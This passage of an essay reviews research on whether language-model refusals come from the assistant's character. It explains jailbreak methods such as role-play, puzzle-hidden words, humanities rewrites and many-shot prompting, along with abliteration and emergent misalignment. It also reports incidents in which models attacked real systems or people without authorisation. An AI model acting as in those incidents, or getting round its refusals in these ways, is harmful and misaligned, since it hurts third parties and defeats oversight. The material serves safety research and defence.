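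In their longer post on the paper, the researchers consider the objection that the second position might also track harmfulness, and that the model might accept some requests because it has misjudged them by that point. To test this, they asked the model whether each of a set of harmless requests could cause harm, while pushing its activations along one direction or the other. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. Pushing along the refusal direction made the model refuse the requests when asked to carry them out, but its answer about harm generally stayed no, so a model can refuse a request that it still classifies as harmless.

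Some jailbreak prompts strongly suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests (training them further on a small set of examples) also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found much the same in three open models. After fine-tuning on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, the models complied with most harmful requests. Yet when a probe of their later layers was given one harmful and one harmless request, it still ranked the harmful one higher more than 97% of the time, about as often as before the fine-tuning. Like the probes that Anthropic uses as filters, this one could have been partly detecting the subject of the request rather than its harmfulness. And because the researchers trained the probe to find this information, the result shows only that the information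 was present, and the models may not have used it.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B during successful attacks. When an attack asked the model to play another character, the harmfulness signal stayed high and the refusal signal fell. Attacks that hid the request in computer code suppressed both. Rewording the request suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active. The model still complied, so a strong refusal signal before the answer is not always enough to produce a refusal.

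The harmfulness signal came back once the model began answering, strongly after the role-play and rewording attacks and moderately after the code attack. The network therefore detected harm in its own answer even when it had not detected it in the request. But the answer had already begun by then, and refusal training mostly affects an answer's first words.

Chua and colleagues then tried to repair the connection. Suppose p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the activations for a prompt align with the harmfulness and refusal directions. For harmful prompts, they trained the model to reduce the penalty

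L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

which disappears only when both signals reach a target level m. They added a similar penalty for the activations during the answer, another that discouraged both signals on harmless prompts, and terms that rewarded explicit refusals and preserved the model's ordinary behaviour. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B, and the models did not refuse more harmless requests.

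So these models had the information they needed to refuse, but ordinary safety training had connected it only loosely to refusal. Harmfulness and refusal aren't completely separate, though. In the original Llama model, their directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and diverged only in the later ones.

Recognising harm is also different from caring about it. A con artist knows that fraud hurts people and commits it anyway. If a harmfulness signal persists through a jailbreak, something in the network still detected the harm, but this doesn't show that the assistant's values were still intact.

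### More than one kind of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as not knowing the answer. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, which ranged from crime and hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions were clearly distinct, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals due to missing information or ability.

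However, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in about the same proportions. The style of the refusal varied with the direction and could be a statement of policy, a request for clarification or a polite change of subject. The researchers then broke the activations down into smaller features and found a core set shared by many kinds of refusal and many others specific to particular kinds. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30–50% of the prompts that were vague, asked for something it couldn't do or treated it as a human.

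According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can each control refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found separate directions for "I don't know" and "I shouldn't" refusals, and adding either one also changed the reason the model gave for refusing.

Political censorship is an especially useful case because few people would attribute it to the assistant's kindness. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) studied models that decline questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese government, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Removing a single political direction ended these refusals in every model, and most then answered correctly. But Qwen3-8B got the events wrong, perhaps because its political direction was entangled with its factual knowledge. In the one model where the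 researchers compared the political direction with the safety direction, the two had little overlap.

A developer can therefore make a model refuse to share knowledge that it still has. This doesn't prove that safety refusals work the same way, but it does mean that a refusal in the assistant's voice is weak evidence that the assistant's values produced it.

### Does character control the gate?

Several results from 2026 suggest that refusal and character are connected. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a direction for a compliant persona and pushed two small models along it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate fell from 97% to 2%. Adding the refusal direction back in the late layers restored some of the refusals, but adding it in the early layers did not. Removing the persona direction from the late layers restored refusal completely, while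 removing a random direction did not.

A persona defined by its compliance would be expected to comply, so the fall in refusals from 97% to 2% is less striking than it looks. The results by layer are more informative because they suggest that the network computes a refusal in its early layers and that the persona determines, in later layers, whether the refusal reaches the answer. In that case the model would have a refusal mechanism over which its character has some control.

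*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports more mixed results. Removing a persona direction from OLMo-3, another open model, changed its decision on only one of 100 requests, whereas removing a direction associated with moral judgement changed 12. This persona direction seems to track the speaker's voice more than willingness to comply, which may explain the contrast with Zhong and Li. In Llama, removing the refusal direction made the model's moral judgements worse, but removing the persona direction did not. So in at least one model, something involved in refusal also contributes to moral judgement.

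People who publish "uncensored" versions of open models use the same removal technique, usually under the name abliteration, and hope to change nothing but refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested this on a task unrelated to refusal. Models read identical evidence about financial markets and bet on whether prices would rise or fall over the coming week. Because this is close to a coin flip, any consistent difference between the original and edited models would reflect disposition, not skill. The study reports that removing refusal changed the models' dispositions, including how optimistic they were.

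That counts against a perfectly clean gate. But a change in optimism about share prices is very different from a change in whether the assistant wishes people well, and any edit to a network this densely connected might have some side effects.

### The compliant model and the malicious one

Research on emergent misalignment offers the most direct comparison of refusal and character. In this effect, mentioned in the first section, training a model only to write insecure code makes it malicious in general. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, wanted to know whether they had simply undone the model's safety training, as a jailbreak might.

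Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant gave the user code with security holes and did not mention them. For comparison, they trained what they called a jailbroken model. According to yongzx's *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, 98% of this model's training examples were benign, and in the other 2% the assistant complied with a harmful request. The researchers then gave the models openly harmful requests, innocent questions such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and tests of deception and of willingness to behave unethically for a reward.

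The jailbroken model accepted harmful requests but stayed largely benign on the open questions. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, but it was less safe overall because it praised the enslavement of humans, gave malicious advice and deceived people.

One kind of training removed refusal and left the good character mostly in place, while another corrupted the character and left refusal mostly in place. Neurologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If one patient loses speech but keeps comprehension, and another loses comprehension but keeps speech, the two abilities probably depend on partly different mechanisms. If refusals simply followed from the assistant's values, the malicious model should have agreed to help with a crime.

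A weakness in the first half of this comparison is that the jailbroken model's training data was 98% benign, and the benign examples could have repaired any damage that the other 2% did to its character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to make a model trained on insecure code behave well again.

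Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also had a better test, a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that the company keeps for internal use. Its developers removed refusals from its training data and then rewarded it for answering every query. On 44 questions designed to bring out malice, it scored 7% for misalignment, with the bad answers confined to a few narrow areas. Its training had pushed it towards compliance much harder than 2% of a dataset would, but it still did not become generally malicious.

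When the researchers trained the helpful-only model to give bad advice in areas such as health or car maintenance, it became broadly malicious, to about the same degree as the ordinary GPT-4o given the same training. Refusal training had neither protected the ordinary model nor made it more vulnerable. But with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores instead of example answers, a helpful-only version of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one, so refusal training may sometimes give the character a little protection.

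The 7% included suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Wang and colleagues had not known about this behaviour, which the model sometimes showed without prompting, and they think it probably generalised from the training to answer everything. Losing a refusal filter would not by itself explain why the model gave such advice unprompted. The training apparently also did some harm to the model's character, though in a limited area.

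They also looked for what had changed inside the corrupted models. The feature that most strongly controlled the misalignment represented a "toxic persona", and in pretraining text it activated on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering GPT-4o toward this feature made it malicious, and steering the corrupted models away from it made them behave better. In that respect it works like the persona vectors described earlier. The feature seems to represent a kind of character rather than switch refusals on or off, as the double dissociation would predict.

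### Could it all be one thing wearing away?

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code eroded the effects of post-training and moved the model back towards its base model, rather than giving it a new character. If so, refusals and good character would be products of the same alignment training and would erode together.

Giordani compared the base, instruction-trained and insecure-code versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The instruction-trained version gave a very low probability to an answer in which the assistant wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The base and insecure-code versions gave it a much higher probability, and their word-by-word predictions were very similar. He also found a direction in the activations that responded to insecure code and to other harmful answers, which suggests that the two disturb a shared mechanism.

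But if erosion were the whole explanation, Betley's insecure-code model should have lost its refusals too, since base models have had no refusal training. It kept most of them. Giordani's detailed example is also a single malicious sentence, and two models can rate the same sentence as plausible for different reasons. A base model might rate it as plausible for a villain in a story, while the corrupted model rates it as plausible for the assistant.

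The persona selection model offers a better defence of the view that refusal and character belong together. On that model, the conversation helps determine which Assistant answers. An openly harmful request closely resembles the examples from refusal training, so it may bring back the original, careful Assistant, while the malicious one may be more likely to answer an idle question about ruling the world. The refusals and the malice would then come from different characters in the same network, each consistent. The comparison between the two models can't rule this out, because the researchers measured how often each behaviour occurred, not which character produced it.

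The effect also varies between models and datasets. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised deception by 23.1 percentage points and misalignment on a general test by 13.4. Among open models, those that were initially better aligned deteriorated more. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that models trained on bad medical, sporting or financial advice were internally similar to one another but generally very different from those trained on insecure code. Assistants may become misaligned in several ways, some of which could affect refusals more than the one Betley found.

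A study of ordinary fine-tuning shows how refusal and character can change together and still be separate. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on harmless material such as maths problems, using six training methods. They measured how often five kinds of jailbreak worked and how far the models endorsed "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy) on a questionnaire. With standard fine-tuning, both measures rose as training went on, so those results alone might suggest that refusal and character are the same thing.

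But they diverged under inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some of the training prompts so that the model doesn't learn to behave badly when nobody asks. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way on maths problems had an attack success rate of only 9.3% at the largest training budget. Yet inoculation prompting was one of the methods under which dark traits clearly increased. Two other methods kept the traits stable, and one of those also had the lowest attack success rate, 8.7%, with some loss of mathematical ability. As in Betley's result, resistance to harmful requests held up under inoculation prompting while the character got worse, though questionnaire answers are a rough measure of character.

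### Training refusals from stated values

Developers may be able to join refusal and character more closely than they did in these models. In the constitution it uses to train Claude, Anthropic mostly explains why it wants the behaviour it describes, partly out of concern that narrow rules could give the model an unwanted idea of what kind of entity it is. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", introduced in 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI reported that models trained this way resisted jailbreaks better, refused fewer harmless requests and handled unfamiliar kinds of prompt better. In 2026, Chua and colleagues still counted such reasoning among the methods that improve robustness.

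The insecure-code research gives some reason to expect this. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the users' requests to give a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. That model did not become malicious. Giordani measured how each version of an example would change the network and found that the changes were often unrelated or even opposed, although the assistant's answers were identical. Models evidently learn from both a behaviour and the apparent reason for it. A refusal that gives a good reason should therefore teach the network more about the assistant's character than a bare apology does.

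But better generalisation doesn't show that the refusals now depend on the model's character. Chua and colleagues made refusals hold up against several kinds of attack without any statement of values, by tying the refusal direction to the harmfulness direction. Reasoning before answering also gives a model more time to work out what the user is really asking for in a disguised request, which would help whether refusals came from a separate filter or from the model's character. Chua and colleagues point out that the methods that improve robustness reveal little about how the model represents safety internally.

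A fairer test would start with two copies of one model that refuse equally often, one trained on refusals without reasons and the other on refusals with reasons. Researchers could then remove the refusal direction from both. If the second copy's refusals come from its values, it should either still tend to decline dangerous requests, because its reasons would remain, or show a visible change in its values elsewhere. Researchers could also train both copies to give bad car advice. If refusal is part of the second copy's character, it should refuse less as it becomes less benevolent, while the first copy should keep refusing, as Betley's model did.

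If a developer made every refusal depend on the assistant's good character, they would lose a useful safeguard, which is a refusal mechanism that still works when that character is corrupted.

Evidence from the models whose internals researchers have studied so far, most of them small and open, suggests that the refusal mechanism is partly separate from character. Character can influence this mechanism, and removing it can somewhat damage a model's judgement and disposition. But a model can stay mostly benign after losing its refusals, or become malicious while keeping them. Refusal and character may be more closely linked in frontier models trained on the reasons for their behaviour. Those models' better scores against jailbreaks can't establish this, because a stronger, separate refusal mechanism would produce the same scores.

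## Attacks that deceive an assistant still in character

A jailbreak can also give the assistant false beliefs while leaving its character and refusal mechanism intact. Fraudsters do the same when they phone an honest employee, pretend to be from the IT department and ask for a password.

The simplest deception attack gives the model a false account of who is asking and why. An attacker can also divide a harmful project into innocent-looking requests that don't reveal what they add up to. A third method puts the request in a form whose meaning the model recognizes only after it has started to answer. The first two methods also fool people, but the third depends on how a neural network reads and writes text. The third also differs from obfuscation that defeats only a filter, since the model itself may fully understand the obfuscated request.

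### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case in which hackers told Claude a false story and divided the work into separate tasks. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while humans chose the targets and approved the major steps.

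The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play, but only the operators were playing a role. They wanted Claude to act as itself and do work that real security firms are paid to do. Their software split the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the copies had no access to the wider plan.

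According to Anthropic, the operators had to convince Claude before it would take part, which suggests that the cover story mattered. But some of the later tasks didn't fit that story well. In one intrusion, Claude created a hidden account for future access, downloaded a company's data and sorted it by intelligence value. A genuine tester might take passwords to prove that a break-in was possible, but would have little reason to sort a client's secrets this way. Perhaps each copy of Claude had too little information to notice the mismatch, or perhaps some had enough and continued without questioning it. We can't tell which from Anthropic's account, because it doesn't describe anyone testing what Claude would do if told the truth.

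Claude also told the operators it had obtained passwords, which turned out not to work, and presented public information as important discoveries. This slowed the campaign, but Anthropic treats it as ordinary hallucination, and there is no sign that Claude was resisting.

### A jailbreak traced step by step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a much smaller jailbreak worked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. Their method breaks the network's activity into features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as bombs or the start of a sentence, and estimates which features pushed the model towards each word it wrote.

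When a user asked plainly how to make a bomb, the model refused. Features for bombs combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Those activated more general features for harmful requests, which produced the first word of the refusal.

The jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in a simple puzzle. The model solved the puzzle, wrote the word, gave one sentence of rough instructions and then declined to go into detail because it would be unethical.

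A model can write a word without first understanding it. The researchers found that separate processes had each supplied part of the spelling of "bomb", and that the model had not combined these parts into the idea of a bomb before writing the word. The assistant had nothing to refuse yet, so the lack of a refusal at this point doesn't suggest that the assistant persona was absent.

Once the word was written, the model could read it, but it still didn't refuse. The next few words came mostly from copying and grammar. The network represented a bomb and a request for instructions without joining the two. Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by activating a feature for making a bomb at that moment. This activated features for harmful requests, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most. This is the study's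 best evidence that the assistant persona was still present, since supplying one missing idea could restore its usual behaviour.

Ignorance doesn't explain why the model continued, because by the time it had restated the task in its own words, its features for making a bomb were about 80% as strong as in the plain request. At that point it had only about a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse, and slightly later about 30% of its possible continuations still avoided giving instructions. After it named the first ingredient, it almost always continued to the end of the clause or sentence. The researchers attribute this to pressure to stay consistent and grammatical, which would presumably affect any character the network was voicing.

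The model refused once it had finished the sentence, with no further message from the user. Features marking a new sentence combined with features for harmful requests to produce the word "However". A variant of the attack that kept the model from ending sentences was somewhat more effective. If another character had replaced the assistant, finishing a sentence would probably not have been enough to bring the assistant back.

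The study covers one partly successful attack on one model. Its method cannot show why a feature stays inactive, so part of the delay remains unexplained. Many newer models reason before answering, which gives them a chance to solve a puzzle like this first. But late recognition is probably not limited to Haiku. In the 2026 experiments described in the previous section, Chua and colleagues also found a harmfulness signal that returned after the answer had begun.

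Haiku could also refuse without understanding the request. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Lindsey wrote "bomb" in an unusual but readable way, and the model refused to explain how to make one. It also refused when they wrote the word the same way and asked how to *detect* one, wrongly describing this as a request about creating explosives. Yet it answered the detection question when the word was spelled normally, and again when the successful puzzle hid the word. The researchers speculate that the odd spelling resembled jailbreaks from the model's training, though they found no direct evidence of this. A failed jailbreak therefore doesn't prove that the assistant understood the hidden request.

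### Harmful tasks in literary dress

Disguises still work on much newer models. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests from AILuminate, an established safety benchmark, as humanities exercises. The exercises included analysing a story, translating bureaucratic prose, reconstructing a fragmented text, resolving a theological dispute and psychoanalysing a rambling memoir. A full answer to the exercise would still include what the original request had asked for.

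The benchmark has 7,047 items, and each attack is a single message that isn't tailored to a particular model. Across 31 models, the attack success rate was 3.84% for the original requests and 55.14% for the rewritten ones. The increase appeared in every category of harm, from defamation to weapons. Success rates for the rewritten requests ranged from 36.83% for the memoirs to 64.68% for the theological disputes.

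The rewritten requests succeeded 9.2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30.2% against GPT-5.4, 73.2% against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The researchers used the companies' public interfaces, so filters may partly explain some of the lower success rates.

Some of the increase may also come from the grading. Three open models voted on whether each answer was safe and were told to call it unsafe when uncertain. Their prompt included the answer but not the request. An essay about a fictional criminal's methods is more likely to leave a judge uncertain than a short refusal, so this rule probably inflated the score more for rewritten requests than for plain ones. But the same judges rated more than 90% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers safe, so they can't have been marking everything literary as unsafe.

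Galisai and colleagues conclude that models often refuse because they recognise the wording of a dangerous prompt, not because they understand what the user wants. That fits the earlier finding that safety training covers too few kinds of text. But the benchmark records only what the models wrote, so it can't show whether a model missed the harm or noticed it and answered anyway.

### Would an honest expert fall for it?

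Honest people fall for tricks like these. A security consultant given a forged contract might break into the wrong company's network, and a machinist might unknowingly make part of a weapon. People usually judge them by what they believed at the time. If the consultant would have turned down an openly criminal job, the break-in shows that they were misinformed, not dishonest. By the same standard, a jailbreak that gives the assistant false beliefs reveals ignorance rather than bad character, and it gives even less reason to think that something other than the assistant was answering.

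In some ways, being deceived is more excusable for a model than for the consultant. A model often can't check an identity or phone the client, and each copy of Claude in the espionage campaign was given only part of the work. Attackers can also try one story after another on a model that doesn't remember the earlier attempts.

But gullibility is also a character trait, and a consultant who never asks about permission is careless. Anthropic found similar carelessness in one of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, which began with a faulty test rather than a jailbreak. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to break into a fictional company's system in an exercise without internet access. But the internet was reachable, and the model found a real company with nearly the same name. It recognised that the company was real but attacked it, assuming that anything it could reach was part of the exercise.

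When researchers replayed key moments, the model's reasoning questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of runs. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked directly whether it was authorised. When researchers then asked who had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's system, it acknowledged every time that it had no permission. The model could evidently recognise the problem when prompted, but it rarely checked for it unprompted. This is a real fault in the assistant, and a developer who had tested only for kindness and honesty could have missed it, but it gives no reason to suspect a different character underneath.

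The comparison with a deceived expert fails when a model recognises the harm and complies anyway. Some models write this out in their reasoning before they answer. In *HauntAttack* (2025), Grok-3-Reasoning, a model from xAI, received a maths problem containing a harmful question. It wrote that the subject sounded dangerous and illegal, then continued for the sake of the exercise. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for classifying such reasoning, distinguishes a model that only notes a risk from one that adds a disclaimer and delivers the harmful content, and finding a relevant rule from arguing that the rule doesn't apply.

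Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, produced this behaviour on purpose. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow short constitutions that forbade helping anyone to cause serious harm. Then they rewarded these models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and gave the original model the same training for comparison. After 60 steps of this second round of training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in this form, and the models trained on constitutions did so for 60%. By 120 steps the rates were about equal.

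The models still reasoned differently. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't cover the request, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. Reminding the character-trained models of their constitution left their refusal rate far below its earlier level.

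These models recognised what they were being asked to do. They still seemed to treat their rules as serious enough to require an excuse for breaking them, which suggests that the trained character was present and rationalising. However, a model's written reasoning may not drive its answer. Because Khursheed and colleagues had rewarded the models for harmful answers, their result doesn't show how often ordinary jailbreaks work this way.

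Models may also have fully understood the rewritten requests in the humanities benchmark. Haiku could write a word without understanding why the user wanted it, but a model that turns a theological dispute into modern instructions has to work out much more of the request, at least by the end of its answer. Some models may recognise the harm only partway through the answer, as Haiku did, and others may see it at once but treat the scholarly exercise as permission. Both cases would count equally as successful attacks.

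### Telling the model the truth

A tester can separate these cases by revealing the true purpose, ideally with the rest of the conversation unchanged, and comparing how often the model goes ahead with and without that information. If the model stops, its compliance depended on the false belief, but if it understands the truth and continues just as often, deception doesn't explain what it did. Stopping doesn't prove that the model has good values, since the malicious models in the previous section also refused most openly harmful requests.

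Activating the missing feature inside Haiku was one version of this test, and the model could then refuse. The original requests in the humanities benchmark are a rougher version, and the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of them. But those requests differ from the rewritten ones in style as well as in how openly they state what they want, so the models may have been reacting to familiar wording. A better test would keep the literary text and add a plain sentence about what it asks for.

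Researchers have come closer to the ideal test with the 2026 incidents. When Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 transcript, the model acted against the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record that the business was long established barely changed this, which is unsurprising because the model already believed the company was real. Correcting the model's mistake about permission mostly worked. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the system and did not try to break in. A more forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero.

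Claude Mythos 5 did worse in another of these incidents, uploading malicious software to a public code library while writing that the internet around it was simulated. Fresh copies of the model, shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion only about 1% of the time.

The researchers then replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan and gave it stronger signs that the target was real. It said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in about 45%, about the same share as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

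The UK AI Security Institute got a worse result from a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools and no filters. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four or more, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

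Six of the seven models compared, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said real people would be harmed. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models.

Mythos 5 may have responded better in Anthropic's test because Anthropic put the truth in the output that the model had just read, while the institute put it in a summary from which the model then worked for up to 50 turns. Anthropic also found that a reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in view, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This looks like a larger version of Haiku's trouble stopping in the middle of a sentence, although the mechanisms may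 be quite different.

Deception therefore explains Opus 4.7's behaviour fairly well but Mythos 5's only in part. Still, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 kept pursuing its assigned task and showed no sign of other goals, so its failure looks more like recklessness by the assistant than another character taking over.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the institute's seven models that never attacked in the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. A model that suspects a test may stop for that reason rather than because of what it has learned about the victim.

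## Attacks that move the model to another character

In a displacement attack, the attacker tries to get a character other than the assistant to answer, so the request doesn't need to be disguised. People who call the assistant persona a mask usually have this kind of jailbreak in mind. It bears directly on how much weight other characters keep after post-training and how far the assistant's traits extend.

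### Routes away from the assistant

The best-known attack of this kind is role-play, in which the attacker describes a character willing to help, such as a criminal or an AI without rules, and asks the model to answer as that character. Developers can't simply train models to refuse all such requests, because novelists, teachers and game designers want models that play roles well.

An attacker can also fill the prompt with a long run of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then add a real harmful question. According to the persona selection model, this works because the network treats the examples as evidence about which Assistant is speaking. One compliant exchange is weak evidence against what the network learned in training, but a very long run of them is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with all requests, so the most plausible continuation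 is another answer. An attacker needs more examples when training has established the refusing Assistant more firmly.

The character that answers is still called the Assistant, so someone reading the transcript might not notice if the character had changed. It may not have changed, because language models are good at continuing patterns, and a model could copy the compliance in the examples without inferring anything about who is talking. If the examples do work as evidence about character, the Assistant should also become careless or callous in ways that the examples never showed.

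A model can also drift from its usual manner over many turns of a conversation, until it does things it would have declined to do at the start. An attacker can cause this deliberately, but it also happens to users who don't want it.

### Measuring distance from the assistant

To test whether a model has left its assistant persona, researchers need a way to measure its position relative to that persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed such a measure for three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

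They began with 275 roles, among them editor, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. That gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer really took on the role, and the researchers dropped roles that the model had hardly ever played. They then averaged the model's activations over the words of the remaining answers, usually in a middle layer, and did the same for answers that the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

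v = ā_assistant − (1/|R|) Σ_{r∈R} ā_r

Here ā_assistant is the average activation when the model answers as itself, R is the set of roles it fully played, and ā_r is the average activation for role r. The further a model's activations lie along v, the more assistant-like it is at that moment.

A subtraction like this always produces some direction, so the formula alone is weak evidence. Lu and colleagues found stronger evidence by looking for the direction along which the roles differ most, without using the default assistant to find it. In all three models, that direction ran from fantastical or bohemian characters (bards, ghosts, tricksters) to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end, though it was nearer the middle on the other main directions. The direction also pointed much the same way as v. So resemblance to the assistant appears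 to be the main way characters differ inside these networks.

Most of this structure seems to come from pretraining. The main directions in Gemma's base model were nearly identical to those in the finished model. When the researchers pushed two base models towards the assistant end and had them complete sentences about their own purpose, the completions described therapists, consultants and similar roles more often and religious purposes less often. This fits the view that developers make the assistant out of helpful human characters the network learned in pretraining.

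The assistant may also be less distinct from other characters in some languages than in others. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a similar direction by contrasting the assistant with five roles far from it. In low-resource languages, which have little training text, the direction was about half as long as in high-resource ones. If the assistant lies closer to other characters in those languages, attacks might displace it more easily, though the vector's length doesn't establish that.

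### Steering and capping

Lu and colleagues then tested whether position on the axis affects jailbreaks. They took 1,100 attempts from an existing collection covering 44 categories of harm. Each attempt paired a harmful question with a system prompt describing a character likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers 0.5–4.5% of the time when asked the questions without the character, and 65.3–88.5% of the time, depending on the model, when the character was included.

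Pushing the models' activations towards the assistant end made harmful answers much less common. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, had recommended vandalism and cyberattacks against polluting businesses, but after the push it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

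Pushing the models the other way, away from the assistant, weakened their identity as AI models. When told to act as a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model, but after the push it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

A constant push risks damaging a model's other abilities, so the researchers designed a lighter intervention called activation capping. It changes the activations h only when they fall below a chosen point τ on the axis:

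h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

With v scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis. If that position is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in a sample of 912,000 answers, some from the default assistant and some from other characters. This was roughly the average position of the assistant's answers. They capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later part of each network.

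Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly. Anthropic's shorter account of the work gives a figure of roughly 50%. Either figure may slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and picked the one with the best combined results on jailbreak resistance and ability. They reported capping results only for Qwen and Llama.

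Even so, this is the best evidence that displacement is real. With the same prompts, holding the model near the assistant in one direction prevented more than half of the harmful answers. But the attacks worked so often to begin with that between a quarter and somewhat over a third of them still succeed after a 60% reduction. Either the cap was too loose to keep the assistant in place, or many of these attacks depend on something other than distance from the assistant.

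### The insider-trading conversation

One of Lu and colleagues' case studies suggests the second explanation is at least partly right. The user's first message told Qwen to be an information broker who helps people trade on inside information. Qwen moved far from the assistant on the axis and answered one unethical request after another.

The user also asked ordinary questions. Qwen moved further from the assistant when it had to invent a life story to answer a question about its background, and moved back when it explained how a hobby trader should do research. After enough such explanations, it had returned to the normal assistant range, although nobody had told it to stop being the broker.

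The user then asked about getting a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. It had consistently given unethical information until then, so its behavior did improve when it returned to the assistant range. But it still gave harmful answers in the other half, whereas without a jailbreak the three models had answered harmful questions at most 4.5% of the time. The questions differ and this is a single conversation, but a model that measures within the assistant range evidently doesn't always behave like the assistant.

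Perhaps the original instruction, which was still at the top of the conversation, influenced Qwen in some way the axis doesn't measure. Or perhaps the axis partly measures what kind of task the model is doing. Explaining how to research shares is typical assistant work, even if a crooked broker does it.

When the researchers replayed the conversation with capping, Qwen still accepted the role, but it steered the user towards ethical alternatives or refused. A model can therefore play a broker while keeping most of the assistant's scruples, so a role's name and manner matter less than the dispositions that come with them.

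### Drift without an attacker

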